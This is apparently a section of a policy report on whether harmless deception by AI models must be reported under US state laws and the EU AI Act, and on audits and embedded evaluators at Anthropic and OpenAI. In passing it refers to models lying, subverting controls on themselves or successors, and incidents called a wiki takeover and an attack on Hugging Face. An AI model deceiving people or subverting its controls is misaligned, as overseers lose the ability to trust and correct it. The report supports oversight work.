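The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. A lie that caused none of these would not count. The developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and must also assess and reduce risks such as losing control of a model. Such a lie could therefore reach the AI Office in a risk assessment, but not as an incident. This makes the AI Office, which has the strongest powers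 over a model, the public body least likely to receive an incident report about a harmless deception.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Is a deception that caused no damage reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only if it subverts the developer's controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Only if it meets closely matching conditions |
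| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Same conditions as California |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | AI Office | Without undue delay | Generally not |
| Voluntary commitments of September 2026 | The public, through evaluators' reports | None | No, though evaluators may publish it |

### Audits and regular summaries

Illinois also requires the largest developers to send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could include a pattern of deception that never amounted to an incident, if the developer had assessed it. From 2029 the state will publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so readers may not be able to tell which developer's agent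 did what.

From January 2028 these developers must also pay for a yearly audit by an independent third party. No other state requires this. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

The auditor checks whether the developer follows its published safety framework and the controls that go with it. If the framework promises monitoring of all internal agents and the developer has left some out, a competent auditor should find the gap. The act does not clearly require the auditor to search the transcripts for lies, which would be the equivalent of writing to DTC. Certifiers approved the insulation later used on Grenfell Tower without discovering what its makers had hidden, and an audit limited to documents the developer provides could fail in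 the same way.

### Embedded evaluators

Developers made broader voluntary promises in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". At the end of the month, several large technology companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not legally binding.

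Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. METR could therefore disclose a deception that did no harm, even if no law required Anthropic to report it. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest tier need permission to publish.

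On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, including when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation.

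Evaluators who work inside the company can see models before they are finished. In September 2026, Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing only the final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development. Evaluators on site can also observe how a model behaves in ordinary internal work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

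OpenAI's programme does not give its assessors the access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who exposed the wiki takeover, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, credits the company in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) with voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also choose who evaluates them, whereas Volkswagen did not choose the engineers in West Virginia who tested its cars.

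Apollo's published terms require its staff to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who contacts them without the company's advance approval. That could discourage employees from passing on warnings quietly. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. It also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.
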